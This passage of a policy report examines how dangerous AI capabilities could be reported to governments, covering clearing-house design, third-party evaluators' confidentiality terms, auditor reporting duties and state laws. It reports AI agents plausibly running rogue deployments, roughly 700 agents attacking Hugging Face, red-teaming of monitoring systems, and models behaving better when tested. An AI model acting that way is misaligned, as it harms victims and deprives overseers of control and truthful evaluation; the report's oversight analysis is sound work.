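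The analogy with software flaws fails because dangerous capabilities are harder to fix. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular product and disappears once the maker fixes it and users update, but a dangerous capability is often part of a model's general skill. Much of what helps a model break into a network also helps it repair one. A developer can restrict who uses the model or train it to refuse certain requests, but neither is as dependable as a patch. Wei and Heim make a similar point about safety incidents, which are probabilistic and hard to fix within the model.

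Even a perfect fix would cover only one developer's model. In the biological example, the design tool produces viable viruses unlike any known ones. DNA sellers screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences, so they would miss these viruses. Forecasts in the example suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. The lasting remedies are therefore better screening and new vaccines, not changes to the model.

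A capability report has to reach more people than a software report does, including some who have never dealt with the developer. It also has no natural publication date. A security researcher can usually publish once the patch is out, but O'Brien's group proposes no equivalent date for capabilities. An academic who agreed to stay silent could reasonably ask how long that would last. When the clearing house receives a report, it could set a publication date, say 90 days later, and have to justify any extension.

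### What a usable report contains

O’Brien and colleagues would include the following in a report:

- the name of the developer, and of the evaluator if it is a separate organisation;
- an identifier for the model;
- a mark showing how sensitive the information is;
- the results of all dual-use capability tests, with their scope and who took part;
- what the developer has done or plans to do about the risk;
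- how much computing power went into the model, on which chips and where.

They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods. These are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a rival system, and the clearing house doesn't need them to rank a report.

This list suits developers better than outsiders. An evaluator usually won't know where the chips were or what the developer plans to do next, and making those fields compulsory would turn away the people the channel is for. An evaluator's form should focus on what others need to repeat the result: the exact version of the model, the access the developer gave, any extra tools or training, how many attempts succeeded and how much a person helped. Working attacks should go in a separate, more tightly protected file, since staff can rank a report without them.

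*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), already sets out a more general form. It has 29 items, selected from 88 found by comparing four existing schemes. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The form covers "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents that have caused it, so the evaluator's finding would qualify even though nobody has been harmed.

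Some parts would fit the example badly. The model's name and version are optional, although a capability report is nearly useless without them. There are boxes for people from non-profits and people affiliated with the developer, but none for contracted evaluators. The compulsory section on the submitter includes an email address, which may put off anyone who wants to stay anonymous. The OECD plans to take submissions through its public AI Incidents Monitor, and a published capability report could serve as a set of instructions if the submitter filled in the optional field for steps to reproduce an incident.

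All of this is easy to change, and Perset and colleagues expect others to make more of the fields compulsory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes standard contents for mandatory reports that would also guide voluntary and citizen reports. If everyone who filed a report answered the same short set of questions, and developers answered some extra ones, the clearing house could compare an evaluator's account with the developer's.

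Agreeing on a severity scale will be harder than agreeing on a form, because one reader might take "high" to mean about ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more. O'Brien and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to lead the work with developers, evaluators, security researchers and other agencies. They would also accept the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, or a research organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

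The Forum seems a poor choice to lead because its members would decide how serious an outsider's finding about their own products had to be before the government acted. They should still take part, since they know what their tests can measure.

Involving many parties needn't take long. The OECD's expert group discussed its framework at four meetings between February and October 2024, with input from business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies, and governments approved it that December. However, its severity levels are words, from "hazard" to "disaster", and agreeing on how many deaths make a "disaster" would probably take longer.

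### Whether weak reports would swamp the office

One objection to an open channel is that serious reports would get lost among weak ones. O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and propose an initial budget of $8 million, which would pay for 15 staff at $400,000 each, $1.5 million of technology, $300,000 of outreach and $200,000 of training.

The budget is $80,000 per report if 100 arrive and $8,000 if 1,000 do. Each staff member would handle about seven reports a year in the first case and 67 in the second. If they worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have 270 hours or 27 hours for each report. Even 27 hours is enough to read a report carefully, call its sender and consult a specialist, but not to repeat a difficult test. The $8 million doesn't include the agencies that would repeat such tests.

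The estimate of 1,000 reports is less certain than the budget. O'Brien's group expects most early reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every quarter. One report per company per quarter on each of the group's six risk areas would make 120 to 240 a year. If the total were 1,000, at least 760 would come from employees, evaluators and the public. The group expects independent reporters to send more reports of lower credibility, and it would discourage general complaints by advertising the channel's narrow purpose. If many users of a popular chatbot misunderstood that purpose, the total could easily pass 1,000.

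An example with invented figures shows why the total number of reports matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are serious, and the clearing house's first check catches 90% of these but also wrongly passes 5% of the rest. It forwards 18 serious reports and 49 others. If outsiders send another 9,000 reports, none of them serious, the same check forwards 18 serious reports and 499 others.

| | 1,000 reports | 10,000 reports |
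| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious reports received | 20 | 20 |
| Serious reports forwarded | 18 | 18 |
| Other reports forwarded | 49 | 499 |
| Serious share of those forwarded | 27% | 3.5% |

A working group could cope with 67 reports, about a quarter of them serious. It would soon stop paying attention if only one report in 29 were serious. The extra reports would also leave staff under three hours per report, so their checks would probably get worse.

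In both cases the clearing house misses two serious reports. Reading reports from known senders first saves time, but it makes the missed reports more likely to be from strangers, whom an open channel is supposed to help. Staff should therefore keep reports that look weak, so that they can reconsider the first if a second describes the same capability. Duplicates can also add details. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the official database and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

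The best evidence on overload comes from the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material online. Federal law requires platforms to report such material when they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, receives the reports and passes them to the police. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study for which the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people across industry, law enforcement and civil society.

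The police had too many reports, but the observatory concluded that their main difficulty was telling which ones mattered. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single image, with nothing to show that investigating one would lead nowhere while investigating the other would uncover a child being abused at that moment.

Small omissions caused much of the trouble. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a box on the form that platforms can tick when an image is a widely shared meme. Ticking it lets officers quickly set the report aside, but many platforms leave it empty. Others omit the uploader's IP address. NCMEC was slow to link reports about the same offender, partly because technology companies kept hiring away its engineers.

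NCMEC marks reports "informational" when they give police little to pursue. These made up 37% of reports in 2021, 51% in 2022 and 50% in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. The share fell to 22% in 2024, though better reports were only part of the reason. In 2023, 18 million reports were marked informational, which implies a total of about 36 million. An AI clearing house would receive far fewer reports, so its staff could read them all.

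The weak reports in the Stanford study came from companies that were legally required to report. Some platforms automate their reports and put little engineering effort into the details. AI developers could do the same, and O'Brien's group warns that vague definitions would lead companies to report too much for fear of liability. A clearing house that excluded outsiders could therefore still receive weak reports. A good form, and staff who tell senders what was missing, would do more to prevent them.

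An AI office would have more freedom than NCMEC to tell evaluators what to look for. American courts treat NCMEC as part of the government. If it told platforms what to look for, their searches of users' files could count as warrantless government searches, and courts might exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put its advice in writing. This problem should seldom arise with evaluators, who usually test a model and don't search anyone's private files.

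Delay is a more likely problem for both. Platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time officers asked for it. In April 2024 Congress voted to extend the period to a year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a clearing house would need them to keep a copy of any version under investigation.

### Who should run the clearing house

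O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious place for the office and listed several candidates. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo for Congress, chose BIS. Its first reason was that BIS already received reports on dual-use capabilities, which stopped being true when President Biden's executive order ended. BIS still knows the chip industry well.

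| Possible host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement agency, such as BIS | Better placed to demand answers from a developer | Companies may say less for fear of penalties |
| CISA | Already shares cyber threat information with companies and agencies | Less experience with biological or nuclear risks |
| Technical institute within NIST | Knows how to test AI models and can't punish anyone | Relies on developers to cooperate |
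| Department of Energy's emerging technology office | Access to secret laboratories and nuclear expertise | Much smaller than the others |
| Neutral body, on the model of NASA in aviation | Reporters are more likely to trust it | Must persuade others to act |

The aviation model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created it after an investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics "or any other person" may report, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and the FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases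 such as crimes and accidents.

NASA received 94,302 reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2017, or 377 per working day, according to an older edition of its *ASRS Program Briefing*. That is more in three working days than O'Brien's clearing house would expect in a year.

It is less clear that the arrangement would work for AI. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. They add that AI developers compete too fiercely to share information readily.

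The aviation system's main incentive also gives outsiders little reason to report. Pilots often file because a report can spare them a penalty for their own mistake, but an evaluator has made no mistake and faces no penalty from a regulator. It is more likely to fear that the developer will sue or stop hiring it, and a neutral host can't prevent either. A neutral host would mostly encourage developers and their employees to report.

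NASA can remove names from aviation reports because it is looking for hazards that recur across thousands of flights. But a clearing house may have to act on a single report, and its staff will want to call the evaluator back the same day, so they should keep the evaluator's name on file, in confidence. An anonymous report is better than none, but Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make follow-up difficult or impossible.

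Sending outside reports to an enforcement agency has some advantages. According to Wei and Heim, research on other products has found that safety improves when the public and third parties can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on what it learns. However, regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports that might make them look bad. Wei and Heim also found that few systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. Several industries use separate systems for the two purposes.

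The technical institute looks like the best choice for outside evaluators, but only by a small margin. Ranking a capability report requires people who understand how the test worked, and developers would have less to fear from an office that can't fine them. The institute would need a partner agency with the power to demand answers. It would also need enough money, and O'Brien's group noted concerns in 2024 that NIST had too little. California instead uses its emergency office, and New York uses its financial regulator. Neither specialises in testing AI models, so both may need to hire or borrow that expertise.

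If Congress creates no office, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that a non-profit such as MITRE could do the job. This wouldn't require new legislation, although companies that shared reports through the non-profit might want protection from antitrust law. O'Brien's group thinks a non-profit might also find it easier to hire, but NCMEC's experience suggests otherwise, and the companies competing for AI testers pay even better.

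## Third-party evaluators as reporters

Third-party evaluators should be among the best sources for a clearing house, because they have already tested the model that a report describes. But most of them work under an agreement with the developer that usually restricts what they can say afterwards. American law does little to limit those agreements.

### What evaluators learn

The state laws on frontier AI give officials a developer's account of its models but no right to test them, whereas evaluators use the models directly. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works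 through a problem before it answers. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored the models.

A regulator that receives a quarterly summary of internal use has little to check it against, whereas METR could compare what the companies said with how the models behaved. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

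Evaluators can also find weaknesses that even an honest developer would leave out of its filings because it doesn't know about them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

### The terms evaluators work under

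Evaluators get this kind of access only if a developer agrees to it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an evaluator that lost either company's cooperation could test those models only after release, and only in the form available to the public.

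The time for testing can be short. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025 and published its evaluation on 7 August, the day the model came out. If the interim report had contained an alarming finding, a regulator told that day would have had six days to act before the release.

Confidentiality terms have loosened. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that the early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In the 2026 pilot, the companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but they couldn't veto the report as a whole.

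Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without readers ever learning that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR noted this in the report only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships made it less willing to challenge redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

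Those comparisons would be useful to a regulator, and an evaluator that has worked inside four companies is unusually well placed to make them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes limits on what its staff can say. They can say that one company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one model better than another at a type of task. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company is close to a particular capability, because this could reveal what they have seen in confidence.

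Some redactions are minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the GPT-5 evaluation: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the company's review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as robust formal oversight. That seems fair for publications, but a confidential report to a regulator would be formal oversight, and the company under examination shouldn't be able to edit it.

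Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, since evaluators handle unreleased models and learn where a company's defences are weak. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. OpenAI has published some information about the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers, which at least lets readers judge how much freedom the testers had.

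The most familiar conflict of interest for an evaluator is being paid by the company it tests. METR avoids this by funding itself through donations, and it takes no money from frontier AI companies or their employees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which a smaller evaluator would struggle to match. But refusing fees removes only part of the pressure, because METR still depends on developers for access and large amounts of free model use, and it could lose both by angering them.

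### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to the most detailed outside report on a frontier AI incident so far. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

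The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test had itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. Several important subjects were out of scope:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
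- how their behaviour had arisen in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good.

OpenAI also chose the dates. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Within those limits, access was generous and improved as the work went on. The investigators started with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They told OpenAI that the data had gaps, and by the end they had about 1,300 records, which OpenAI said were unredacted. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

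METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It cited intellectual property and allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except as noted in its report.

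The public learned a good deal from this, including that about 700 agents took part in the attack. But METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

Critics focused on the limits OpenAI had set. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work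 with outside experts such as METR.

Their complaint is mainly about the law, since OpenAI did more than anyone could have required. Setting up a federal investigator would take years, but in the meantime legislators could let evaluators share what they already know with officials. If the law had allowed METR to send a regulator its unredacted findings, officials could have read all the extracts and heard what the investigators thought lay outside their seven questions.

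### Four possible rules

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can attack the control systems of a power grid, and the developer disputes the result. A legislature could choose among four rules, from weakest to strongest:

- **May publish.** The evaluator can make its finding public, within whatever limits its contract sets.
- **May tell a regulator despite a contract.** The evaluator can send the full finding to a named office, and the developer can't enforce a confidentiality clause to stop it.
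- **Must report if the developer does not.** The evaluator tells the developer first. If the developer hasn't reported the finding by a set deadline, the evaluator must.
- **Must always report.** The evaluator sends any finding of the specified kind to the regulator, whatever the developer does.

METR's recent work is close to the weakest of these. A right to publish works well for general conclusions, such as METR's judgement about rogue deployments, but poorly for the power-grid finding. The more dangerous a capability is, the less an evaluator should publish about it, and a vague public warning would give defenders little useful information.

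Permission to tell a regulator solves that problem and adds no paperwork. But the evaluator has to choose to use it, and a developer could reasonably see that choice as a breach of trust and invite someone else next time. O'Brien and colleagues found that several kinds of finder have reasons not to tell the government what they know. For an evaluator, the most serious reason is probably the loss of future access.

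When the law requires an evaluator to report in certain cases, the evaluator doesn't have to choose whether to do so. It can tell the developer about this duty at the start, and the developer can't later accuse it of disloyalty. People who depend on each other's goodwill often find it easier to follow a rule than to use their own judgment.

An unconditional duty to report is the fastest option, because evaluators don't wait to see what the developer does. It would also produce two reports of many findings and deny the developer any credit for coming forward. Anthropic's draft bill imposes such a duty in a narrow class of cases, requiring registered evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. For serious but less urgent findings, a duty that applies only when the developer stays silent seems better. American law has placed a duty of this kind on financial auditors since the 1990s.

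### How financial auditors report illegal acts

A company listed on an American stock exchange must hire an independent accountant to audit its accounts. The company pays the auditor, who reads its confidential records, so the auditor faces a conflict similar to the one in AI testing. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995 to set out what auditors must do when they come across illegal acts.

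An auditor who sees signs of an illegal act must first work out whether one probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. Most cases can end there, with the company correcting the problem.

The duty becomes stricter if three things are true: the act has a material effect on the financial statements, senior management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure would reasonably be expected to make the auditor qualify its opinion or resign. The auditor must then report its conclusions to the full board. From that point the deadlines are very short:

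- On Monday, the board receives the auditor's report.
- By the end of Tuesday, one business day later, the company must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
- If no copy arrives, the auditor has until the end of Wednesday to send its report to the SEC.

An auditor who resigns instead must still send the report. Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports, and the SEC can seek penalties against auditors who wilfully fail to send them.

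This arrangement gives the company a chance to report first, so an honest company loses little. The company can't keep the problem from the SEC by dismissing or ignoring its auditor. It must also publicly disclose an auditor's resignation, whereas a participant in METR's pilot could withdraw without outsiders finding out.

Three features of Section 10A would need changing for AI. The first is its trigger, illegal acts, because it is generally legal for a model to be good at hacking. A law could instead require evaluators to report a breach of the developer's published safety framework, or a capability above a defined level of danger. A breach would be easier to establish than a dangerous capability, provided the framework was specific enough to show whether the developer had broken it.

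Capabilities are harder to define, and a high threshold could bring reports too late. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by the AI evaluator Apollo Research, suggests an approach that could help. Apollo would identify the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous, and rank them by how close they bring it to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about such skills as soon as they found them. Apollo proposed this for developers, but evaluators could use the same list to decide which findings to report. They could put minor skills in a routine report and keep the short deadlines for skills that bring a model close to an unacceptable risk.

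One business day is also too short for many technical disputes. An AI evaluator may need to repeat an experiment, perhaps with tools the developer has to supply, whereas an accountant can often settle a question by examining a document. Five business days would be more realistic for most findings, with a day or less for an imminent threat to life.

Finally, AI evaluators have few detailed standards for deciding what matters, unlike financial auditors. Apollo Research also argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models' inner workings, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, an evaluator could truthfully report finding no danger and still mislead the regulator. A reporting duty should therefore require evaluators to describe what access they had, even when they found nothing.

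### What current laws and pledges require

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that largely follows California's and New York's but also requires large AI developers to undergo annual third-party audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the country to mandate such audits. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

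The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors some independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

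However, the audit checks compliance, meaning whether the developer wrote a safety framework, followed it, published what it had to and kept proper internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test what a model can do. An auditor might discover that the developer skipped a hacking test it had promised to run, but wouldn't have to run the test itself.

The auditor doesn't have to tell the state anything either. It gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If an auditor found the missing hacking test in March and delivered its report on 1 June, the state might not hear about it until 1 July.

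The developer can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Even if officials ask to see the report, the Act lets the developer give them a redacted version. The Act also lets the developer impose confidentiality on the auditor, with no stated exception for talking to the state. Officials would probably notice a missing annual report, but would be less likely to notice that a redaction had concealed something important.

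California does not require audits, but two bills in its legislature deal with auditors. AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them, but the audit report itself would go to the company. SB 813 relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems with the state's approval. The bill had advanced in the legislature when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, published *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. State approval would make a reporting duty easier to enforce, because the state could withdraw approval from an organisation that concealed a serious finding.

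The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. They don't need to if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The code calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't specify what that access should include. The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, along with any available reports from the evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. An EU regulator can therefore see more of an evaluator's own work than a Californian regulator can, but still receives it from the company.

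Companies have also made promises, including the White House accord of September 2026. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would work there for longer than a normal test lasts, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedding could solve the problem of short tests, but it might also make evaluators more reluctant to cause trouble for people they work with every day, which is a reason to settle their reporting rights before they start.

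| Text | Outside testing or audit | Who sends the results to officials | Duty on the evaluator or auditor to tell officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Not required; large developers publish how far evaluators took part | No one has to send an evaluator's report | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | The developer, after redaction | None |
| EU code of practice | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | The developer, subject to confidentiality | None |
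| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal requirement | None in law |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Voluntary | No legal requirement | None in law |

### Protection from retaliation

An evaluator who wants to report concerns to officials has little protection in the United States. California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including violations of SB 53. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that neither protection extends to contractors. Evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government investigation.

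The institute points out that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. If a contractor and an employee ran the same test, only the employee could safely report the result. The institute suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. That wouldn't help an organisation like METR, which works with several companies and isn't employed by any of them.

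Illinois gives employees stronger protections than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but doesn't say whose employee. The definition could arguably include an auditor's staff. But the same part of the Act requires developers to tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice in the developer's own workplaces or by writing to each employee at least once a year. This suggests legislators had the developers' staff in mind.

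European law gives more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, and people who work for contractors, when they report breaches of the laws it covers. It can also protect the organisation they work for. People who have reasonable grounds to believe a report is necessary to reveal a breach aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can waive this right. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules. In practice this is close to permission to tell a regulator despite a contract, but it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities that break no law.

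American legislators could copy much of this in a few lines. They could void any contract term that prevents an evaluator from reporting to a named office, and bar lawsuits over reports made in good faith, as Section 10A does for accountants. It would be much harder to stop a developer from quietly choosing another evaluator the next year. The developer could give many innocent reasons for the change, so even a rule against retaliation would rarely catch it. Such a rule can also be weak. California's maximum penalty for retaliating against an employee is $10,000, which a large frontier developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 11 minutes.

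### Whether a duty would cost evaluators their access

Developers could respond to a reporting duty by inviting fewer evaluators or showing them less. METR's own statements suggest that this concern is real. Even though it had no duty to report to a government, METR offered companies the option to leave its pilot silently, and it considered future cooperation when it edited the Hugging Face report.

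Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators with full access would find 20 serious problems a year, and that developers would report half of them without any pressure. Suppose also that requiring evaluators to report would lead developers to cut voluntary access by 40%.

| | Serious problems found | Problems the government hears about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary access, no duty | 20 | 10 |
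| Voluntary access, duty to report | 12 | 12 |
| Compulsory audits, no duty | 20 | 10 |
| Compulsory audits, duty to report | 20 | 20 |

When access is voluntary, the duty gives the government two more reports but leaves eight problems undiscovered, including some the developer would have fixed. If developers cut access by 60%, evaluators would find only eight problems, and the government would receive fewer reports than it did without the duty. In general, the duty increases the number of reports only if the share of access that developers keep granting is larger than the share of problems they would have reported anyway.

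Even this example probably overstates the value of a reporting duty when access is voluntary. It assumes that developers withdraw at random, but those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to withdraw, which would leave evaluators spending their time at the companies that needed them least.

Companies would face some pressure to keep their evaluators. Large developers in California, New York and Illinois must publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a company that stopped using them would have to disclose this, and customers and insurers might ask why. Nobody knows how strong this pressure would be, because frontier evaluators don't yet seem to have worked under a reporting duty anywhere.

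Compulsory audits change a developer's incentives because it can't legally go without an auditor. In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue could afford that, but it would be breaking the law openly. It could instead do less testing of its own, so that the auditor had less to find. If that meant a material change to its safety framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

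Some of the objection remains even then. The developer chooses the auditor and might choose a lenient one. It could also write a vague framework or interpret "reasonably necessary" access narrowly. These problems are familiar from financial auditing, and they call for rules about who qualifies as an auditor and what the audit must cover. The state could also pick the auditor from an approved list, so that the auditor would not fear losing next year's contract. None of these problems is a good reason to let an auditor stay silent about a serious breach it has found.

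Illinois could therefore adopt a version of Section 10A before its first audits in 2028. If an auditor found a serious breach and the developer did not tell the state within five working days, the auditor would have to send the state an unredacted report. The developer's secrets would have some protection, because the state already exempts unredacted audit reports it holds from public records requests.

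For now, allowing evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation to report to a regulator is safer than requiring them to do so. They would also need immunity from lawsuits and a ban on contracts that forbid reporting. A reporting requirement could be limited to imminent threats to life. Developers must already report incidents that pose such a threat to the authorities within 24 hours, so a company that intended to obey the law would have little reason to turn away an evaluator because of the requirement.

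## Reports from civil society groups, researchers and the public

Academics, campaigners, ordinary users and victims of an incident who examine a model without the developer's help have no privileged access to lose by reporting on it. They also see much less than an invited evaluator, usually only the public version of the model, the documents its developer publishes, and the damage if something goes wrong. California has given them an official channel for reports, and the EU lets them complain in some circumstances.

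### California's public channel

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for "a frontier developer or a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. The sender doesn't need to live in California or have suffered any harm. Developers and the public use the same online portal. Cal OES links to it from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where it promises confidentiality. The page has no information about what evidence a member of the public should attach or whether anyone will reply.

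Under the statute, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, the form must collect four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Developers can answer all four easily, but outsiders often can't know whether a model was in internal use. The list also omits the name of the model, the sender's contact details and any supporting evidence. Cal OES can add its own fields, and it would need these three to follow up on an outsider's report.

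Explaining why an incident qualifies is the hardest part for an outsider. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, and the authorities will usually hear about deaths or billion-dollar losses anyway. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, requires no harm, but this deception mostly happens on the developer's own computers. Outsiders are therefore most useful when they can link a known harm to a particular model, or when they notice that something a developer has disclosed may be legally reportable.

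All four categories also involve a frontier model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Damage from such a worm wouldn't count as a critical safety incident unless the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages frontier developers, but not the public, to report incidents involving smaller models. The law also doesn't cover discrimination or disinformation, as critics told CalMatters, a non-profit news site.

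Even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to California officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same definition of a reportable incident applies to reports from the public, so Hugging Face, the victim, had no qualifying incident to report either. It could have written to the office anyway, but the office would not have been obliged to read the message.

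Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on use of the portal in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many reports the public has sent. Its first annual report, due in 2027, will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, which need not include any reported by the public. Public reports that the office doesn't review would therefore not be counted. The office could fix this without new legislation by also stating how many public reports it received and how many it reviewed.

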